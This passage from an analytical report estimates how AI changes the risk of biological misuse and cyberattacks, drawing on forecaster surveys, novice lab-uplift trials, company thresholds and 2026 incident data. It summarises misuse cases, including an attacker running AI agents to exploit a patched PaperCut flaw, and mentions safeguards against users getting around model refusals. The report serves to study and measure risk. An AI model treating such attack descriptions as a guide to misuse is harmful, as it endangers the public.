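In Righetti's simulations, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% (90% range 0.02–1.4%) to about 1% (0.15–13%). Expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year (146–35,000) to 14,000 (1,200–305,000). These death figures are medians, so the means would be higher. If AI could also help discover new dangerous viruses, the estimates would be 1.3% and 52,000 deaths.

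Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, and their median estimate of expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. They had read a draft containing Righetti's values, so their similar results only weakly confirm those values. Individual answers differed widely, and some reviewers' ranges for the same parameter didn't overlap.

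Without AI, people with PhDs account for 76% of the chance of a release, although fewer than one in a thousand of the people counted have one. With AI, graduates account for 61% of the chance.

The hypothetical trial would measure only one of the changes in the table, the rise in graduates' ability from 1% to 11%. That change alone would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 0.47%. The other two-thirds of the increase comes from Righetti's assumptions that AI would also double PhDs' ability, make the "others" group much more capable and, by improving the odds of success, double the share of people without PhDs who try. These effects are plausible, but a trial with graduates couldn't confirm them.

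Better attack plans, by contrast, don't change the estimate, because Righetti assumes that AI's help with planning would roughly cancel out the lower average ability of the people it brings in. The share of graduates who are not stopped is also unclear. The text gives 50%, the summary table implies 33%, and the main tables imply 26%. The summary table labels this value as the share caught or stopped, but the calculation uses it as the share who succeed. The published totals fit 26% best. At 50%, the yearly chance of an epidemic with AI would be about 2% instead of 1%.

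The share who try and the death toll are the most uncertain inputs. By the measure in "A worked estimate from score to expected losses", each accounts for 38% of the uncertainty in the PhDs' part of the baseline. Laboratory ability accounts for 10% of the uncertainty for PhDs and 21% for graduates. Even a perfect laboratory trial would therefore leave most of the uncertainty unresolved.

Righetti's evidence shows that willingness to attack is hard to estimate. A count of past cases suggests that about 0.01 graduates per million would attempt an attack each year. A comparison with presidential assassination attempts suggests 0.1 per million, and forecasters' answers ranged from below 0.01 to 100.

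### What the forecasters expected

The survey behind several of these inputs came from the Forecasting Research Institute, which questioned 46 experts in biosecurity or biology and 22 superforecasters. It asked for the annual risk, in 2028, of a "human-caused epidemic" that kills more than 100,000 people. Participants then answered again on the assumption that AI had reached a particular level of ability by early 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* gives these medians for the experts:

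| Assumption | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five expert teams on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with two safeguards | 0.4% |

The Virology Capabilities Test contains questions about how to solve problems in virology experiments. The first safeguard is for AI companies to prevent users from getting around their models' refusals. The second is a legal requirement for companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. The superforecasters' answers were similar.

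The survey's 0.3% baseline and Righetti's 0.15% measure different things. The survey counts only epidemics with at least ten times as many deaths as Righetti's minimum, but its term "human-caused" could include attacks by states and laboratory accidents. Righetti also drew on the survey, so the two estimates aren't independent.

It's odd that the experts estimated a higher risk when AI did well on a written test than when it had enabled half of non-experts to make a virus. They may have taken the test result as a sign of other dangerous abilities, such as helping skilled attackers. Assuming that AI reaches a milestone early also implies fast progress in general, so the increase to 1.5% may not all be due to the tested ability.

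OpenAI's o3 matched the best team by April 2025, years earlier than most participants had expected. Without safeguards, the survey's estimate for today would therefore be 1.5% instead of 0.3%. But that estimate depends on what the experts thought a high test score would mean in practice, and later laboratory evidence suggests it meant less than many had assumed.

The estimated effect of safeguards also depends on who controls the models. In the survey's more detailed description, the first safeguard requires leading models to be proprietary. As with worms, refusals would protect much less if an open-weight model could give the same help.

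### From test answers to laboratory work

AI helps novices a great deal with biology questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices did on-screen tasks with either AI and the internet or the internet alone. AI raised their average accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and from 5% to 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test. The study reports a 4.16-fold overall gain, but that is a ratio of odds (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one). Accuracy rose about 3.5-fold.

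Laboratory work gave a different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with the internet alone or with the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the models' biological safeguards off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks resembling the steps needed to make a virus, without instruction from staff. Most earlier public trials of hands-on work were short or had ten people or fewer.

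Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). A standard 95% interval for the effect of AI runs from about 10 percentage points worse to 7 points better. The ten-point rise in Righetti's scenario is therefore unlikely for those models on those tasks.

A smaller benefit is quite possible. The group with AI got further on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). The estimate for completing all three core tasks was 1.3 (0.69 to 2.35).

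In Righetti's model, making graduates 1.3 times as likely to succeed would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic only from 0.15% to 0.16%. Making them 2.35 times as likely, the top of the range, would raise it to 0.20%. This calculation leaves out any effect on PhDs or on willingness to attack.

The trial was too small to show whether AI helped, because so few people succeeded in either group. Experts and superforecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. At the observed success rates, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of finding a statistically significant effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. According to METR (2026), the result led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat.

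The trial's success rate without AI can't be used directly in Righetti's model. Replacing the 1% baseline for graduates with 6.6% would double the yearly chance of an epidemic, to 0.33%. But Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory, simplified some tasks and paid participants to keep attending, whereas a real attacker would have to find materials, combine all the steps and stay motivated. The trial is better evidence of how much AI helps than of how many people could make a virus.

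It is also a weak guide to newer models. One task began with choosing materials and a method, which participants could do entirely on a computer. Hong and colleagues recorded 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, but only 12 completed the task, which suggested that most had failed at the hands-on work. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the participants' notebooks and found that only 29 had used a combination that could work, and that the AI models had often given wrong advice.

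The success rate among people with a workable plan was therefore 41%, not 21%. At that rate, about 25 of the 60 people who started the task would have completed it if they had all had a workable plan, instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since people who avoided bad advice may also have been better at laboratory work. But Rodriguez and colleagues, who work at SecureBio and RAND, found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and give better answers to poorly written questions, so a new trial could well find a larger effect.

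METR proposes running such trials about every six months to check the faster benchmarks. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, and developers released four new leading models while it was under way. UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* announces a project to study how closely benchmark scores track real laboratory ability. Until there is better evidence on this, an analyst who converts a biology score into a share of people able to make a virus is relying mostly on judgement.

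### How companies set their thresholds

Anthropic and OpenAI both have a threshold for models that substantially help people with basic technical training to create biological weapons. These people correspond roughly to Righetti's graduates.

In a 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic had estimated that a fivefold uplift in scores would add significant risk, while an uplift of up to 2.8-fold would be acceptable. Plans written with the model scored an average of 63%, compared with 25% for those written with the internet alone, an uplift of about 2.5-fold. Although this was below the 2.8-fold limit, Anthropic decided that it couldn't rule out dangerous capability and released the model with stricter safeguards.

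A ratio is an awkward threshold for a score that can't exceed 100%. The internet group averaged 25%, so even perfect plans would have produced only a fourfold uplift, short of the fivefold limit. The largest possible uplift shrinks as the comparison group's score rises. In tests of Claude Mythos Preview that Anthropic reported in 2026, PhD-level biologists scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 without it, so the uplift could not have exceeded 2.7-fold. None of the plans was fully workable. Righetti's threshold of ten percentage points is easier to use in a risk model, because the analyst can add it to the share of people able to make a virus.

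A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond the tools available in 2021, in creating known biological threats. The threshold has no numerical cutoff. In 2025 the company warned that its models were close to reaching it. In July of that year, it began applying the High safeguards as a precaution, without definitive evidence that a model had reached the threshold.

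Righetti argues that crossing the thresholds in the main scenario would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which includes thousands of deaths. But the extra 12,000 deaths a year are an average. In most years there would be no epidemic, and in a rare year there might be millions of deaths. OpenAI doesn't specify in its definition whether a small chance of a huge disaster counts the same way as a likely harm.

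Newer tests measure more than how much a model helps novices. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes OpenAI's tests of whether a model can predict experimental results and invent methods in computational biology. It also describes a test by Sequitur Research of how much simulated laboratory work the model can do by itself. These abilities matter more for skilled attackers and for discovering new threats. Their effect on risk is also harder to estimate, because trials with experts are harder to run. METR notes that experts are difficult to recruit and that success is harder to define in original research than in a known procedure.

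Skilled users matter because PhDs account for most of the baseline risk in Righetti's estimate. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) discusses five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which scientists used Claude for biological research that raised concerns about misuse. The cases don't establish that any of the scientists meant harm, so they can't provide an estimate of the share of skilled users who try to cause it.

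### Hands-on skill, willing attackers and false precision

Sceptics argue that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily get from text. The trial offers some support, since both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. In the task that Rodriguez and colleagues re-examined, 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed.

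But tacit knowledge isn't always a strong barrier. Hong and colleagues expected growing cells to be difficult because it relies on practical technique, yet 55% of the people without AI succeeded. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The strength of the barrier therefore varies between tasks, which a single percentage for "laboratory ability" hides.

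The second objection is that hardly anyone wants to start an epidemic. Most terrorists don't try to kill as many people as possible, an epidemic could kill their own supporters, and bombs are easier to make. Righetti replies that a few ideologies do favour mass death, and that people acting alone have fewer allies to protect. Public records may also miss many attempts. These records show about one US case every three years for one poison, but some experts believe the true number is above ten a year.

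Righetti's baseline may still assume too many attempts by people with little training. If the rates in the table applied to everyone in each group, about 2.6 people a year would spend at least a month trying to make a virus for an attack, nearly all of them without a PhD. That is far more than public cases suggest. Lowering the rate for the "others" group would hardly change the baseline, because so few of them could succeed, but it would matter more once AI had made them capable.

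The third objection is false precision. If the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic were 0.15%, there would be a 93% chance of seeing none in 50 years. At 1% a year, that chance would still be 61%. Half a century without one therefore can't show which figure is closer to the truth. Righetti's ranges also overlap, since the baseline could be as high as 1.4% and the estimate with AI as low as 0.15%.

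Righetti accepts that much of this uncertainty may never go away, but argues that explicit numbers help people see where they disagree and that developers have to make decisions anyway. As with the cyber models, the ratio between the two scenarios is more reliable than either total. But the sevenfold rise includes the assumed side effects, and the change that a trial of graduates could measure would account for only a threefold rise.

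## Checking estimates against what has happened

Victims of a cyberattack rarely know whether the attacker used AI, so nobody can compare a risk model's estimate with last year's actual losses from AI-assisted attacks. An analyst can still test the model by using it to predict something that people do count, recording the prediction before the count is published, and then comparing the two. By late 2026, there was enough evidence of AI-assisted attacks to test parts of the published estimates this way.

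### Writing the prediction down first

The invented example in "A worked estimate from score to expected losses" had 1,400 intrusions a year with AI and 400 without. Most intrusions never reach any public record, so the prediction has to allow for that:

expected reports = intrusions × share noticed × share of those reported

If victims notice half of all intrusions and report a fifth of those, the analyst should expect 140 reports with AI and 40 without. If investigators recognise AI's role in only one in ten of the extra 100 reports, anyone who counts confirmed AI attacks will find ten.

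Forecasters also have to state which source's count they will check the prediction against. For the first half of 2026, Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* lists 239 flaws under active attack, compared with 82 on CISA's list, while VulnCheck counted 495. A forecast of 300 exploited flaws would have been too high compared with Flashpoint's and CISA's counts but too low compared with VulnCheck's.

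An estimate with a wide range passes a test too easily. Four of the inputs behind the 1,400 intrusions could each be wrong by a factor of three, which gives a 90% range of 16 to 1,260 reports with AI. The range without AI is 4 to 360, so most plausible counts would fit both ranges. Calibrating on an earlier year gives a better test. If there were 60 reports in the last year before attackers had useful AI, the model implies 3.5 times as many now, or 210. Errors in the number of reachable systems then cancel out, provided that defences and reporting habits haven't changed.

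### Obstacles to a fair test

Defences do change, however. If attempts triple while the success rate falls from 6% to 2%, the number of successful attacks stays the same, and an analyst who sees only the successes will miss both changes.

AI use is also hard to see from outside. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attackers, identified the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. They had planned to use it on a large number of targets. The group's chief analyst, John Hultquist, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that there were probably many more for every one it could trace. That is plausible, but an analyst would need a numerical estimate to correct a count. CISA's catalogue has a field for whether ransomware gangs have used a flaw, and a similar field for AI would help. Such a field could have recorded the case in The Hacker News' *Hackers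 Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026), in which AI agents used an unknown flaw to get full control of a machine.

The hardest obstacle is that nobody can observe 2026 without AI. One substitute is to compare two groups that AI should affect differently:

AI's effect ≈ change in the affected group − change in the comparison group

An analyst could use difference-in-differences, for example by comparing the change in attacks that need a new exploit with the change in fraud by a company's own employees. The method works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is a strong assumption when criminals can move from one kind of crime to another.

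### Exploited flaws from January to August

The broadest evidence for 2026 comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, gives its main figures. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Over those eight months, attackers exploited about 18 flaws a month, some 70% more than the 2025 average of 10.5. (The "almost 100%" in Woollacott's article on the same study doesn't match these averages.)

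Zero-days rose only from 8 to 11 a month. Without August, which had 22, the average was about nine, close to the rate in 2023, when Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 100 that year. Attacks on flaws that already had a public fix grew much faster, from about 2.5 a month to 7. Google's researchers suggest that attackers may be using AI to compare the software before and after a fix and work out an exploit from the difference.

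The total can serve as a test. Suppose one analyst had predicted no change from 2025, or 84 exploited flaws in eight months, and another had predicted a doubling to 168. The actual number was 141, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. If flaws come under attack independently of each other, a count of 141 is more probable under the second prediction by a factor of

(168 / 84)^141 × e^(84 − 168) ≈ 900,000

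This likelihood ratio overstates the evidence, because attacks come in clusters, for instance when attackers find several flaws in one product. If clustering tripled the variance, the ratio would be about 100, which still clearly favours the doubling. But the ratio doesn't favour AI as the cause. A third analyst who predicted the same doubling because software makers were disclosing twice as many flaws would score just as well.

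VulnCheck's data show a much smaller change. Newly exploited flaws rose only 10% from the previous half-year. Timing may explain part of the difference, since VulnCheck's figures stop in June and miss the jump in August. The lists also differ in what they include, so an analyst who had seen both could choose one to support a claim of either a surge or a lull.

### A campaign seen from the attacker's side

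The security company GreyNoise tracked one AI-run campaign closely enough to measure how far the attacker got at each stage. On 27 August 2026, the maker of PaperCut, which is office printing software, published a security advisory. Four days later, an attacker who was probably Russian-speaking began comparing the patched and unpatched versions. The attacker used OpenAI's Codex software to run hundreds of agents on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They broke into a real target in just under four hours and controlled its whole Windows network about two hours later. In the full campaign, which began the next day, the agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds.

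The campaign compromised at least 440 PaperCut systems at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. The percentages below are accurate only if every system counted at one stage was also counted at the stage before it.

| Stage reached | Systems | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker got in | 440 | – |
| Collected passwords or other credentials | 280 | 64% |
| Took secrets stored by Windows | 147 | 53% |
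| Gained control of the Windows network | 12 | 8% |

Fewer than 3% of the break-ins led to control of the network, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra took over the simulated Zero Energy network in every completed run. Much of the gap may be due to the attacker not following up on every victim, rather than to the victims' defences. In the first hour of the full campaign, the attacker gained control of 8 networks out of 78 break-ins, or 10%. The 3% is therefore a lower bound on what this attacker could have achieved, and a better estimate would require knowing how many networks the agents tried to take over. The DeepSeek model was probably also less capable than Astra.

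The campaign supports one part of the cost models, the idea that attackers can be limited more by their capacity to exploit break-ins than by their capacity to break in. It is a poor guide to the average campaign because large campaigns are more likely to be discovered. Education accounted for 204 of the 440 systems, but GreyNoise thinks this probably reflects who buys PaperCut. GreyNoise had been tracking the attacker's server since July. Without that tracking, the campaign might have looked like 395 separate break-ins with no sign of AI.

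### A marked rise, without a number

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, describes attackers combining ready-made hacking frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses. The frameworks search exhaustively and cost little to run, but their noise makes them easy to detect.

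Three weeks earlier, the NCSC's annual report had given a different impression. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise along with the number of flaws found. The two statements are compatible if attackers were mostly using old weaknesses. Extra attacks through a forgotten password or a flaw from 2021 would not raise a count of newly exploited CVEs, and a benchmark of new exploits wouldn't predict them either.

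Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is roughly eight times the daily rate. Many of these attacks are thought to have involved AI, but the count doesn't separate them from the rest. The number of separate attacks may also have risen less than the number of reports, because one breach at a shared supplier could produce reports from many of its customers.

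Both records could overstate the change if noisy tools make attacks easier to notice. They could also understate it, because attackers who use AI to go undetected appear in neither. Together with the PaperCut campaign, the records make it hard to argue that AI had no effect on attacks in autumn 2026, but they don't provide a multiplier for a risk model.

### Figures with two readings

Epoch AI examined serious flaws at 21 notable organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% more in May. The surge began when Anthropic gave selected companies access to Claude Mythos Preview under Project Glasswing. It looks like proof that the model was far better at finding flaws, but the project also included up to $100 million in credits for using the model. The number of flaws found is

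flaws found = spending on the search × flaws found per dollar

The May figure is 3.6 times the baseline. That works out to about 20% more flaws per dollar if spending had tripled, or 40% fewer if it had grown sixfold. Developers' experience doesn't settle how much of the rise came from the model. Mozilla rated the model equal to elite security researchers, but it found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited program that several AI scanners had already checked. A fair test would give an older model and a newer one the same code and budget. Failing that, an analyst could compare the rise at companies in the project with the rise at similar companies outside it.

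Even if the model caused the entire surge, the surge could increase or reduce exposure. Fixing a flaw removes one way in for attackers, but publishing the fix also shows them where to look. An AI agent from Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Mascellino reports that one group of attackers exploited it within four days of disclosure and five more groups within seven.

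The share of AI-found flaws that attackers use is just as ambiguous. Garrity had counted 1,061 such flaws by July, and attackers had exploited 14 of them (1.3%), about the same as the overall figure of 1.4%. In *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026), Garrity takes this as evidence that AI is helping defenders more than attackers for now. Defenders may indeed be fixing these flaws before anyone can use them.

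But attackers may not have got to the AI-found flaws yet. Among flaws that VulnCheck listed in early 2026, the median delay between publication and known exploitation was 80 days. If the AI-found flaws had been public for about that long, the number eventually exploited could be nearer 28 than 14. The comparison with 1.4% is also uneven, because that figure includes attacks on flaws from earlier years.

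By November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) had traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, two of them known to be exploited. The exact 95% interval for the exploited share is 0.05% to 1.6%, so it could still match the overall exploitation rate. Anthropic had listed 37,966 findings but marked only 217 as fixed, which seems to undermine the idea that defenders moved first. But the count of 217 is probably too low, since software makers usually publish a CVE once they have a fix, and there were 442 CVEs. Some findings also need no fix; the curl maintainers, for example, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's scanner.

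An analyst could test the two readings by following the 1,061 AI-found flaws for a full year, alongside flaws that people found in similar products in the same months. If attackers are just late, the share of flaws exploited will keep rising in both groups. If defenders moved first, that share should level off sooner among the AI-found flaws, and any attacks should mostly hit unpatched systems.

### How good were the capability forecasts?

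Forecasts of AI capabilities are easier to score than forecasts of harm, and several predicted slower progress than occurred. In the survey described in "Estimating the risk of computer worms", the median expert expected AI to reach the key threshold in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029. In the biosecurity survey, most experts expected AI to take until 2030 or later to reach test results that OpenAI's o3 had already achieved by April 2025.

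The biology forecast was clearly wrong. The worm forecasts look too late, but nobody can score them until someone runs the study of hackers that would show whether AI has reached the threshold. The best recent evidence comes from a developer using its own AI. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system reproduced 1,724 Linux flaws and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, at a cost of $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per exploit. These exploits give full control to someone who already has limited access to the machine, so they wouldn't let a worm in from outside. But they make it hard to believe that writing exploits will remain the bottleneck until 2029.

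Forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would pass a written test, but they overestimated how much it would help people in the laboratory. Before the laboratory trial in "Estimating the risk of biological misuse", they expected AI to more than double novices' success rate, but the trial found no clear benefit. An analyst who corrects only the first error, by making every forecast date earlier, will probably overestimate the risk. Two surveys and one trial are too few to tell whether forecasters usually make these errors.

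Official forecasts tend to be safer and less informative. In an assessment of the period to 2027, the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that AI tools would give more state and non-state groups the ability to break into systems. British intelligence analysts use that phrase for a probability of roughly 80–90%. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is

(forecast probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the November evidence is enough to call the forecast correct, a probability of 85% scores 0.02, compared with 0.25 for a forecaster who always says 50%. But "more groups" could mean three or three thousand, so the good score says little about risk.

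The NCSC's newer warning of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents could be properly tested if the agency keeps its definition of a nationally significant incident unchanged. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) gives a baseline of four a week, which had been fairly steady for months. At that rate, a quarter would have about 52 incidents, and chance alone would usually keep the total between 38 and 66. A total of 100 would therefore support the warning, but 55 would be within the expected range.

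### SaferAI's saturated scenario

SaferAI's nine cyber models take results from two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, as inputs. Epoch AI found that Cybench is essentially saturated, so a much better model would get the same score and leave every factor linked to Cybench unchanged. On BountyBench, the best agent in the December 2025 report had solved only 5 of 47 tasks. Later models do far better on related tests, but those tests use different flaws and give different hints. Rerunning the BountyBench tasks with a current model would be an inexpensive way to find out how close AI is to the saturated scenario, in which it solves every task in both benchmarks.

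For ransomware against small firms, the saturated scenario raises the most likely annual loss from $103 million to $196 million. Murray and colleagues' model implies about $600 million a year in ransom payments worldwide, which would rise to about $1.1 billion if every gang's income grew in the same proportion. Chainalysis had already counted $813 million in 2024. Payments of $1.1 billion in 2026 would therefore match the saturated scenario when measured from the model's baseline, but would be only 40% above the 2024 figure. Because the baseline is so uncertain, one year's payments can't confirm or refute the scenario.

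A low total wouldn't refute the scenario either, because the scenario assumes that gangs have full use of the AI. A model that scores 100% in its developer's tests may refuse to help criminals, or may be released too late in the year to affect that year's losses. The PaperCut attacker used a DeepSeek model, not the strongest model available. Analysts should compare losses with the scenario for the AI that criminals could use at the time.

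### Data that could separate the models

Google DeepMind's study of attack costs suggests that AI mainly lets criminals attack faster and at larger scale, while SaferAI's models put less weight on the number of attempts (see "Filling the gaps with expert judgement: nine cyber risk models"). Each possible effect of AI leads to different predictions:

| Data | If AI mainly adds attempts | If AI mainly improves the chance of success | If AI mainly raises harm per success |
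|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts seen by sensors or in AI companies' logs | Rise | Little change | Little change |
| Share of attempts that succeed | Little change, or a fall | Rises | Little change |
| Insurance claims per 1,000 policies | Rise | Rise | Little change |
| Average size of a claim | Little change | Little change | Rises |

The 2026 evidence so far leans towards Google DeepMind's view. The PaperCut campaign stood out for its speed and breadth, and the NCSC describes cheap, exhaustive attacks on familiar weaknesses. But neither source gives the share of attempts that succeed, so the comparison in the second row is still missing.

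Insurers know how many customers could have made a claim, which gives claims data an advantage over most breach statistics. But a rise in claims could come from more attempts or a higher success rate, so claims data can't separate the first two columns of the table. Insurers also require certain protections, so their customers may see a smaller rise in successful attacks than everyone else.

Incident reports could fill part of that gap if investigators recorded how far each intruder got, how long it took and what evidence of AI use they found. Failed attacks rarely lead to reports, so a success rate calculated from reports would be too high.

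AI companies' logs include failed attacks. When Anthropic investigated an espionage campaign that ran largely without human help, it saw attempts on technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and found that only a few had succeeded. In a separate study, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous users now stood out for how well they organised AI's work rather than for their technical skill. If other companies find the same, risk models that group attackers by technical skill will need to group them differently.

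The 832 accounts are an unreliable measure of the number of attackers, since one person can open several accounts and better detection leads to more bans. Attackers who run open-weight models on their own computers leave no logs with any company. As more attackers do this, records from commercial models will cover a smaller share of AI-assisted attacks, and a fall in bans could mean only that attackers have switched to open-weight models. Networks of decoy systems, like the ones GreyNoise runs, would still record their attempts. An analyst could compare the attempts recorded in the weeks before and after the release of a strong open-weight model, and check whether the change is largest for the kinds of flaw that the model exploits best in tests.
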